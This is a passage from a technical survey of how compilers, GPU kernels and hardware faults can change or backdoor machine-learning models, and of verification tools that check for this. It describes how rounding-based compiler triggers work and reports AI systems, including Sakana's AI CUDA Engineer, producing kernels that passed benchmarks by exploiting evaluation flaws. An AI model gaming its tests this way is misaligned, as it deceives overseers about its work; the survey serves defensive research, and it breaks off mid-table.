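If compilation changes no score by more than δ, it can change the predicted label only when the two highest scores are at most 2δ apart, or 0.000002 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Ordinary images rarely have scores this close, so to find a trigger, the researchers adjusted images until the top two scores were almost equal and kept those whose label changed after compilation. They then kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as the label still changed in more than 80% of trials. The remaining pixels formed the "trigger".

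The disagreements are real and repeatable, and someone who could feed prepared images to a compiled model might exploit them. But "backdoor" is a loose term for them, because a backdoor usually lets an attacker add one small pattern to almost any input and get a chosen answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that natural triggers are relatively large. In one example, they could vary 25,373 pixels but had to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The search looked for any change of label rather than one chosen by an attacker. It also isn't clear that the compiled model was the one in error, because both versions round their calculations and the researchers had deliberately moved the image to a point between two labels.

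Natural triggers are closer to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to make a model err. Every classifier has a boundary where its two best labels tie, and different rounding shifts that boundary slightly. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation, because further training greatly weakened the planted backdoors, but the researchers still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers per 1,000 inputs in the same three models. The results for the 31 popular models are good evidence that compilers preserve decisions only approximately, but they give little support to the idea that compilers create backdoors by accident.

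### How far this reaches large language models

The language models in both papers are classifiers, so neither team reports an attack on a model that writes text. Chen and colleagues attacked BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on classifying computer programs and Yelp reviews. After compilation, the trigger worked 99% of the time. A classifier chooses one label from a short list, but a chatbot may choose thousands of words or parts of words in a row, so an attacker who wanted a particular text would have to control many choices.

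The size of the model is no obvious obstacle to a malicious compiler. A large language model is also a graph of operations, and Clifford and colleagues found that their check had a negligible effect on running time. A more practical limit is that many companies serve such models with hand-written kernels and ready-made libraries, so the compiler may process only part of the calculation.

It is harder to judge whether a malicious supplier could rely on rounding in a large model. The 16-bit formats that large models usually run in produce bigger deviations, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack worked better with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. But the deviations also vary on a busy server. Yang, Deng and colleagues explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) that a server processes several requests together, and the size of the group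 can change the order in which a kernel adds its numbers. The same question can then produce slightly different results at different times. A backdoor that needed one particular deviation might work only some of the time, and it would take an experiment on a large model to find out.

### Verified compilers and translation validation

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so they can miss a trigger that nobody could guess, but a mathematical proof can cover every input.

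One defence is a verified compiler, which comes with a computer-checked proof that every program it compiles keeps the meaning of its source code. Yang and colleagues describe CompCert as the first realistic example for the C language. Its proof also covers floating-point arithmetic, so CompCert can't rearrange a sum in a way that changes the rounding. A deep-learning compiler with the same guarantee would block both attacks, because it could not add ImpNet's check to a model or create a deviation for a malicious supplier to exploit.

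The guarantee would also rule out many of the rearrangements that make deep-learning compilers worth using. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that kernels with a fixed order of addition are about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library at matrix multiplication. Proving a compiler correct also takes a great deal of work, and users have to switch to the verified compiler. They still need to know that the executable they installed is the compiler that was proved correct, which is Thompson's problem again. Clifford and colleagues add that trusting the proof also means trusting the software that checks it.

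Translation validation avoids the need to trust the compiler by checking each compilation separately. A validator turns the program before and after compilation into formulas. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then looks for an input on which the two versions disagree. If the solver proves that none exists, that compilation was correct, regardless of who wrote the compiler. Alive2 does this for LLVM, a framework used to build many compilers, and MLIR-TV does it for MLIR, a form of code used inside deep-learning compilers.

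MLIR-TV only approximates floating-point arithmetic and long sums, because the solver would otherwise take too long. Chen and colleagues considered this kind of validation as a defence and concluded that it could not yet address their attack. It covers a limited set of compiler transformations and looks mainly for logical errors in the compiler, which their attack does not need.

### Proofs that treat numbers as exact

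Since 2025, several groups have built tools that compare GPU kernels or whole models by algebra. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) introduced Volta, which they describe as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta runs both the kernel being checked and a trusted reference kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output is a formula in the inputs. It then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

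Softmax, a step in every large language model, is a good example. It turns a list of scores x₁, x₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

A faster kernel subtracts the largest score, m, from every exponent as it goes along:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / (e^(x₁ − m) + e^(x₂ − m) + …)

The factor e^(−m) appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels and the two formulas are equal. On a real GPU, the kernels would return slightly different numbers because of rounding. Volta ignores that difference because its proofs are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision. It even treats converting a 32-bit number to a 16-bit one as no change.

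Volta proved that optimised kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, including some written by AI systems, were equivalent to simple reference versions. Comparing the formulas took less than three minutes in each case. Volta also rejected three of the seven kernels in a widely cited tutorial because their threads could read and write the same memory in the wrong order. Volta's main limits are that data sizes must be known in advance and that it compares only one block of threads from each kernel, assuming the other blocks behave alike.

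Vu and Tan (2026) applied a similar method to 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects. Their tool, *Racer*, examines all the blocks of threads and can follow a calculation through several kernels in a row. It proved 1,698 of the kernels equivalent to a reference in the configurations they checked. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and Volta detected only 9 of the 82. Racer could not run 499 kernels because they used instructions or forms of coordination between threads that it doesn't support.

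Six of the 82 bugs caused errors so small that they would pass ordinary tests as rounding errors. One kernel stored r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a small constant, and later needed to recover v. The correct formula is v = 1/r² − ε, but the programmer had written 1/r² + ε, which gives v + 2ε. The extra 2ε falls within the test's tolerance, but an exact algebraic check would expose it because it allows no tolerance.

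AI-written kernels make such checks more urgent. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports that 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels were wrong, although all had passed the tests of KernelBench, a standard benchmark. One faulty kernel added up only half of a column of numbers. In a simulation with 400,000 outputs, the resulting error never exceeded 0.0005, and the benchmark tolerated errors of up to 0.01. The paper's tool, Dirigo, also uses real numbers. It saves time by checking only a few positions in the output, for all possible inputs, because an accidental bug usually affects many positions. A saboteur's change might affect only a few, so a security check would have to cover every position, as Dirigo did for 1,646 of the kernels.

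*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks the plan for dividing a model's training among many GPUs. Bugs in such plans are fairly common, and the researchers counted 79 in three training systems. For example, if several GPUs each calculate part of a result and the plan leaves out the step that adds the parts together, training continues with wrong numbers and no error message. TrainVerify proves that the divided calculation gives the same result as the original model for every input. It handled the training plans for Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and took up to 47 hours for the largest. These proofs also use real numbers, and they assume that the kernels and communication libraries do what the plan requires, so tampering with those components would not affect the proof.

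The choice of real numbers affects the two attacks differently. ImpNet's check changes the function the program computes, so a tool that compared the whole compiled program with the original model would get two unequal formulas. It would not have to guess the trigger, because the formulas cover all inputs. Racer has already found a harmless case of this kind, a kernel that went wrong only when an input exactly equalled a threshold of 0.5. With a complicated trigger, the solver might run out of time, but the tool would then report the comparison as undecided. This is still a prediction, because Vu and Tan looked for accidental bugs in individual kernels, not for sabotage in a whole compiled model.

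The attack by Chen and colleagues would pass the same comparison. Their malicious model and its compiled version are the same function in exact arithmetic, since the compiler has made no logical error. The backdoor depends entirely on rounding, which these tools leave out. A proof of equality would be correct, but a user who took it as a sign of safety would be wrong.

### Proofs that include rounding

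Yang and colleagues built a checker that tests whether two compiled kernels return exactly the same bits. It represents each sum as a tree that records the order in which the kernel adds the numbers. If two kernels round in the same places and have matching trees for every output, their results are identical for every input. The checker sometimes fails to identify equivalent kernels, but it is designed never to report two kernels as equivalent when their results can differ. It works on code for both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

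This work is meant to improve reproducibility, but it could also help protect against a malicious model. A company could scan and test one version of its model, then accept only compiled kernels that match that version bit for bit. The deployed model would then have no deviations that the tested version lacked. The company might still miss a trigger that already worked in the tested version, so the method would need to be used alongside backdoor scanning.

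Yang and colleagues also worked out the order of addition inside cuBLAS, although its source is secret. They wrote an open version in Triton that matched the library's matrix multiplications bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They established the match by experiment, so it doesn't prove that the closed library contains nothing else. Outsiders can, however, compare the library with this independent version or use the open version instead.

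Other recent projects combine proofs and tests. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) compares AI-written kernels with a formal specification and reasons about floating-point values, whereas an earlier system, ProofWright, used real numbers or integers. *RESOLVE* (2026) first replaces each kernel with a simpler program and tests that both return the same bits. It then proves the simpler programs equivalent by treating their values as exact real numbers, but the proof sets no limit on how far their rounded results may differ.

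*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model in Hugging Face's software and in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Its tool, Emerge, detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers later confirmed. Emerge uses a solver for steps that it can express as formulas, but only random tests for fused kernels whose inner workings it can't inspect. Random tests could miss a trigger hidden in one of those kernels.

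| Work | What it compares | Numbers in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and colleagues (Volta) | Two GPU kernels | Real |
| Vu and Tan (Racer) | Two kernels or sequences of kernels | Real |
| Biberstein and colleagues (Dirigo) | A PyTorch program and an optimised version | Real |
| Lu and colleagues (TrainVerify) | A model and its plan for training on many GPUs | Real |
| *RESOLVE* | Two GPU kernels | Real, after tests for identical bits |
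| Zhan and colleagues (Emerge) | Two implementations of a model | Random tests replace proof for opaque kernels |
| *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* | A kernel and its specification | Rounded |
| Yang and colleagues | Two compiled kernels | Rounded |

For NVIDIA GPUs, Volta, Racer, Dirigo and the bitwise checker all examine PTX, the lowest-level code that NVIDIA documents publicly. Yang and colleagues warn that the closed translator from PTX to machine code may still reorder additions. An attacker who altered the translator or the driver could change the calculation after the proof was complete. NVIDIA is in the best position to extend these checks to machine code, because outsiders would first have to reverse-engineer the instructions.

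## How much do compilers, kernels and libraries change a model's answers without any attack?

An untampered language model can give two different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. But rounding can make the answers differ even with the randomness switched off. To detect tampering, a defender has to know how large these ordinary differences are, and how well developers notice accidental faults that cause larger ones.

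### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. With the same weights and prompt, greedy decoding should produce the same text every time.

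In practice, two runs of the same model can diverge when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs had produced identical text until the next word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run then continued from different text, so the rest of their output differed too.

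The difference in rounding often comes from other people's requests, because a kernel's order of addition can depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In September 2025, Horace He argued in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers had commonly blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Changes in batch size also cause answers to vary on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times and received 80 different outputs, according to Suiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*.

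In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs. They ran test questions alongside other, randomly chosen questions, 50 times for each setting, with four models on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one Huawei chip. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in tokens with middling probabilities.

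Softmax accounts for this. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂))).

A small change δ in the difference between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Rounding therefore matters most when the probability is near 0.5. The effect was about the same size on all four chips and in versions of Google's Gemma model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

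Studies disagree on how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, using a single GPU and batches of 2 to 16. Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller batches, using two or four GPUs and batches of 8 to 32. Neither result is a safe rule for a commercial server, which may handle far larger batches.

### How far apart the answers get

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on whole answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding and repeated the runs in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16-bit, but with 10 fraction bits to BF16's 7) and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, across the 12 configurations on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

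| Model | Accuracy, percentage points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Answer length, tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. They could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models, so part of the gap in length comes from the experiment's limits.

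The 9-point spread amounts to fewer than three problems, because the competition has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16. Its wording varied far more, with over 90% of its MATH500 answers diverging somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Averaging repeated attempts also reduces the variation. When the model chose tokens partly at random, averaging 16 attempts at each AIME problem left a spread of 1.7 points between configurations in BF16, and averaging 64 left 0.4 points. Using FP32 removes nearly all the variation but takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Another remedy is to use kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The study included no very large models, so the spread in a leading commercial system could be different.

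If an auditor repeats a prompt on another machine and gets different text, that is almost no evidence of tampering. Sabotage that lowered a model's score on a small test by a point or two could also look like ordinary variation, unless the auditor repeated the test many times.

### Monitors that read the model's internal values

Some companies also monitor a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, for example to detect deception or misuse. Developers usually train a probe under one configuration and then run it under whatever batch size and number format the server uses.

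*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether probes still classify text the same way when the batch size or number format changes. The study trained 768 probes on three models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and spam from ordinary messages. Only 0.076% of the classifications changed, or about one in 1,300, when the probes were applied at the end of the prompt, but 2.8% changed when they were applied at the twentieth token the model had generated.

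Most of that increase came from differences in the generated text. The probes' verdicts changed in about 0.15% of cases where two runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed. In BF16, changing only the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token 25% of the runs had different tokens. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

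The probes' average accuracy moved by only 0.31 points at the twentieth token, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. A company that tracked only the average would miss most of the changes in individual cases.

Film reviews and spam are also easy test cases. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to numerical differences, because they look for rare events and must keep false alarms very low. The study did not test tampering, but its results suggest that activations at the prompt are a steadier baseline than generated text. An altered kernel that shifted those activations by much more than rounding does would be easier to detect from the activations than from the text.

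One configuration failed completely. Gemma-3-4B produced values too large for FP16, and 80% of the stored data turned into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. A failure this obvious is easier to catch than a fault that leaves the model mostly working.

### A compiler fault at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, users of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, complained that its answers had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account, traces the problem to three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in time, none of them caused by an attack.

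One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 (InfoQ, 2025). A second bug, a misconfiguration of TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in XLA, the compiler that translates models into machine code for TPUs.

The compiler fault affected the choice of the next token. Claude's software first narrows the vocabulary to the most probable tokens, then picks one at random. Finding those tokens takes time because the model is spread over tens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a fast approximate search, known as approximate top-k, and accepted that it might make mistakes among the least probable tokens. The compiler fault sometimes caused the search to lose the most probable token.

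In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced this to mismatched precision. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32, which TPUs handle natively. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top token could disappear from the list. In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate search.

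The new code went live on 25 or 26 August. Anthropic withdrew it from the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September, when it realised that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

The failure was hard to reproduce, and the same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. The search failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its result depended on which operations ran before and after it. Switching on a debugging tool could also change the behaviour.

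Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer with one bad token can still earn full marks. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the problem had appeared. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints seem contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change that had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

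Users noticed the problems, and Anthropic thanks them in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic then replaced the approximate search with an exact one, moved more of the calculation to FP32, and worked with the XLA team on the compiler. It also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers customers use.

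The case is good evidence that a leading developer can serve a miscompiled model for days without its own tests detecting the fault, though it doesn't show that anyone has exploited such a weakness. Users could report this fault because it affected them at random, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would give ordinary users nothing to report.

Anthropic had another such episode the following spring, this time in software that runs above the toolchain. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) describes two months of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Three faults in the software around the models caused the problems, not the models themselves. Internal tests again missed the faults. According to InfoQ (2026), staff had been using different versions from the public, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

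Published cases are a poor guide to how often compiler faults reach users. Anthropic says, in a passage Willison quotes, that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

### AI-written kernels that pass their tests

The usual test for an AI-written kernel runs it and a trusted reference on a few random inputs and accepts the kernel if their outputs are close enough. KernelBench works this way, and AI systems have repeatedly produced kernels that pass without doing the calculation.

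The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch, and its original report called the kernel archive "verified". Outside readers tested the kernels and found that the system had cheated. Sakana AI admits in a statement, reproduced on the web page *AI CUDA Engineer*, that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* also records.

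Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports kernels that passed KernelBench with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the test conditions and checks the backward pass used in training.

*KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's own developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, catalogues the tricks. Some submissions call an existing library instead of containing a new kernel, which breaks the rules of the exercise but still gives correct results. Others contain a kernel that does nothing, and pass because the test reads its output from memory that has been used before. Such a kernel would return garbage in a real model. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that this kind of gaming was so common that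 the model's developers had to enforce strict rules during training.

Tests can also miss faulty kernels when their error tolerances are too loose. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels that passed even though they skipped most of the work. In a softmax over a very long list, each correct value was about 0.0000025, but the test allowed errors of up to 0.01. One output had only 0.3% of its values filled in. An automatic check for cheating missed both kernels because it looked for calls to existing libraries, and they made none.

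It is harder to say how common wrong kernels are. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes, such as a missing square root, in nine kernels. All nine passed a test at one fixed data size. Varying the size and tightening the tolerances exposed all of them, without rejecting any of 15 correct kernels. Because the mistakes were planted, the experiment gives no error rate for real AI systems.

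In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public collection whose own checks had apparently accepted them. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. Because their tolerances might be too strict, they also counted failures that don't depend on a tolerance, such as returning different bits on repeated runs, and found that 39.5% of the kernels had such failures.

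That figure depends heavily on a check for kernels that replace a NaN or an infinity with an ordinary number. Of the 1,043 kernels in the figure, 868 had done this, and without the check the share falls to 8.7%. The kernels' creators may never have meant them to handle such inputs, but engineers rely on NaN as a warning that a calculation has gone wrong, and replacing it with a plausible number removes that warning.

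Kernels in established software libraries have similar problems. Vu and Tan concluded that an ideal conventional test, one that tried every possible input value, could have caught 47 of the 82 bugs they found with Racer. The other 35 depended on what an earlier program had left in memory, depended on thread timing, wrote outside the area that the test inspects, or caused errors too small to exceed the tolerance.

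None of these studies reports an attack, but the gamed kernels resemble sabotage more than ordinary bugs do. A programmer's mistake is as likely to be obvious as subtle. An AI system that keeps whichever kernels score best will tend to keep errors that its test doesn't detect, which is the kind of error a saboteur would look for.

Testing has become stricter in response. Besides varying data sizes, some developers now repeat each calculation to see whether the result changes. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel with a supposed 104-fold speedup that was reading garbage from memory and passed every check until the company added such a test. Repeating a calculation does not catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time.

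Other tools try to prove that a kernel uses memory and threads safely. *KernelArmor* (2026) applied this approach to 1,370 kernels. Matrix multiplications and related workloads made up 75% of its inconclusive results on KernelBench, partly because the tool has trouble modelling the numerical libraries they call.

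## Can a change below the training code end up in the weights?

If a kernel miscalculates during inference, the error affects one answer. During training the same error can change the weights, and every later step starts from the changed weights. In simplified form, one training step is

W_(t+1) = W_t − η·g_t,

where g_t is the gradient at step t and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. If the toolchain or hardware adds an error e_t to each gradient, then after T steps the errors have directly shifted the weights by −η(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T).

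Suppose each training step adds an error of size 1. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, and their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps give a total of about 100. Errors that always point the same way give a total of 10,000. These totals leave out feedback, because later gradients depend on the weights that the errors have already changed. Training may therefore correct an error or amplify it. Most of the evidence about which happens comes from accidental faults.

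### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is a hardware error that changes data or a result without raising an alarm. It is rare on any one chip, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Google expected such errors to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Silent data corruption caused six of them, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

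*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers attributed 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to numerical errors or silent data corruption, and traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Finding the cause of such an interruption took several hours to several days.

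During Gemini 2.5's training, Google's software immediately repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the software repeated about 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, which works out to about one in every 6,700 training steps. The true rate could be higher, because the software did not repeat steps that looked normal.

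Many errors do look normal. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many gave wrong results only with particular kernels, number formats or ranges of input values. When the researchers repeated the workloads that had exposed the defects, the worst GPUs gave a wrong result every time and the least affected about once in 100 million repeats. Error-correcting memory did not catch these errors because they arose in the arithmetic circuits, and temperature and clock readings looked normal.

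Engineers usually suspected their own software first. In one investigation, they started ten training runs from the same saved copy of the model. The loss, which measures prediction error, jumped in six runs but at different steps. A programming bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the irregular pattern led them to a defective GPU.

### What corrupted training does to a model

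Ma and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on real faulty hardware. A cloud provider gave them 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent data corruption, and they paired each with a healthy server. The two servers in each pair trained the same model on the same data, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

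They first looked at single training steps, copying the correct weights to the faulty server after each one so that errors could not build up. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. They then let the errors accumulate while training a 32-layer language model from scratch. The loss on every faulty server remained almost identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights steadily diverged. One faulty server's weights matched the healthy server's exactly until about step 450, when the first error occurred and they began to diverge quickly.

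The drift shows that hardware errors reach the weights, but it is weak evidence of harm. Models trained on most of the faulty servers drifted at similar rates, although some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly sets training on a different path, and the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate. Much smaller disturbances might cause similar drift.

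Their second experiment supports that interpretation. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set of mathematics questions, models trained on faulty servers gave different answers from the healthy server's model on up to 42% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 57% of the answers. Accuracy usually stayed about the same.

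One model's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy server. On two other servers, the loss jumped earlier and training recovered. The timing of an error can therefore matter as much as its size. Each experiment ran on one server, so the results don't show how one faulty server would affect a run that spans thousands.

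In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated faults so that they could control when and where they occurred. They flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In detailed tests on the smallest model, every run with faults ended with different weights from the fault-free run, but most had about the same loss. A larger change in the weights did not always mean a larger loss. The experiment was a stress test with much more frequent faults than real ones, so its results don't predict what would happen in an ordinary training run.

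*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu et al., 2026) compared the immediate effect of a fault with its effect at the end of training, using two models of about 130 million parameters. Some faults caused a large jump in the loss, but their effects faded as training continued. Others barely affected the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. A developer who watches only for sudden jumps could therefore miss some faults with lasting effects.

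Zheng and colleagues also found that the loss is a weak warning signal. When they changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

### A kernel that rounded in one direction

Hardware errors are mostly irregular, but a kernel runs the same instructions at every step, so a flaw in its rounding can push the weights in the same direction thousands of times. Qiu and Yao traced one such case to its cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025).

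The kernel was flash attention, a fast way to compute attention. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different words. Since 2023, people training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had reported that the loss sometimes exploded after several thousand steps when they used flash attention with BF16, the coarse 16-bit number format. Switching to FP32 or ordinary attention prevented the problem, but nobody had explained it.

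Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs by training a 12-layer GPT-2 on the same data in the same order each time. They replaced parts of the calculation with more precise versions until training became stable. They traced the fault to the second layer, at the step that multiplies attention weights by a list of values and adds the results. Computing only that step in FP32 prevented the failure.

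Rounding to the nearest representable number normally produces errors in both directions. Here, most of the larger errors were negative because many of the values were negative and some attention weights were exactly 1. In one of the paper's examples, two numbers add up to −4.70399, but the nearest BF16 number is −4.71875, so the stored result is too low by about 0.015.

This error then entered the gradient. Qiu and Yao show that the resulting gradient error for one weight matrix is approximately

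α·(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)·R,

where α is a fixed scaling factor, c_i is the rounding error's contribution at word position i, and R is a matrix that stayed similar from step to step. If the contributions had been positive as often as negative, they would have largely cancelled. Their sum was consistently positive in the steps before the failure, so the kernel kept pushing the weights along R until the loss exploded.

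To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the number that the kernel subtracts inside the softmax so that no attention weight was exactly 1. The altered kernel computes the same function as the original in exact arithmetic, but a small GPT-2 trained stably with it for 600,000 steps. Algebraic checkers that treat numbers as exact would have accepted both kernels, even though the original ruined the model.

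Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on two kinds of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei chip, but they studied only GPT-2 and can't say how often the same mechanism affects larger models or other number formats. The training loss also exploded, which any developer would notice. The experiment shows that a tiny bias in a kernel can accumulate in the weights, but not that such a bias can stay hidden or produce a particular behaviour.

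### Reinforcement learning with two sets of software

Companies often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing time, so developers usually generate them with fast inference software such as vLLM, which makes that software part of the training process. Separate training software calculates the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their kernels add and round numbers differently.

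Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared inference software with training software on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The inference software gave some tokens a probability of 1 when the training software gave them 0.

Let π(y) be the probability of an answer y according to the training software, μ(y) its probability according to the inference software, and R(y) its score. The basic method should move the weights along the average of

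R(y)·∇log π(y)

over answers drawn from π, where ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. In practice the answers come from μ. The average is then biased, because some answers turn up more or less often than the formula assumes. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish this bias, which pushes training toward a wrong solution, from excessive variance, which can make it stall.

The textbook correction multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), so an answer with probability 0.20 in the training software and 0.25 in the inference software would count for 0.8 of its normal weight. For long answers, the weight can become extreme because it is the product of a ratio for every token. A ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens would give a weight of about 22,000. Real ratios fall both above and below 1 and partly cancel, but a few answers can still dominate. Developers therefore cap extreme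 weights or discard the answers that have them, which brings back some of the bias.

The damage from the mismatch was hard to measure because reinforcement learning can fail for many other reasons. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated its effect with VeXact, inference software whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first but started to deteriorate after step 280.

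| Reward | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
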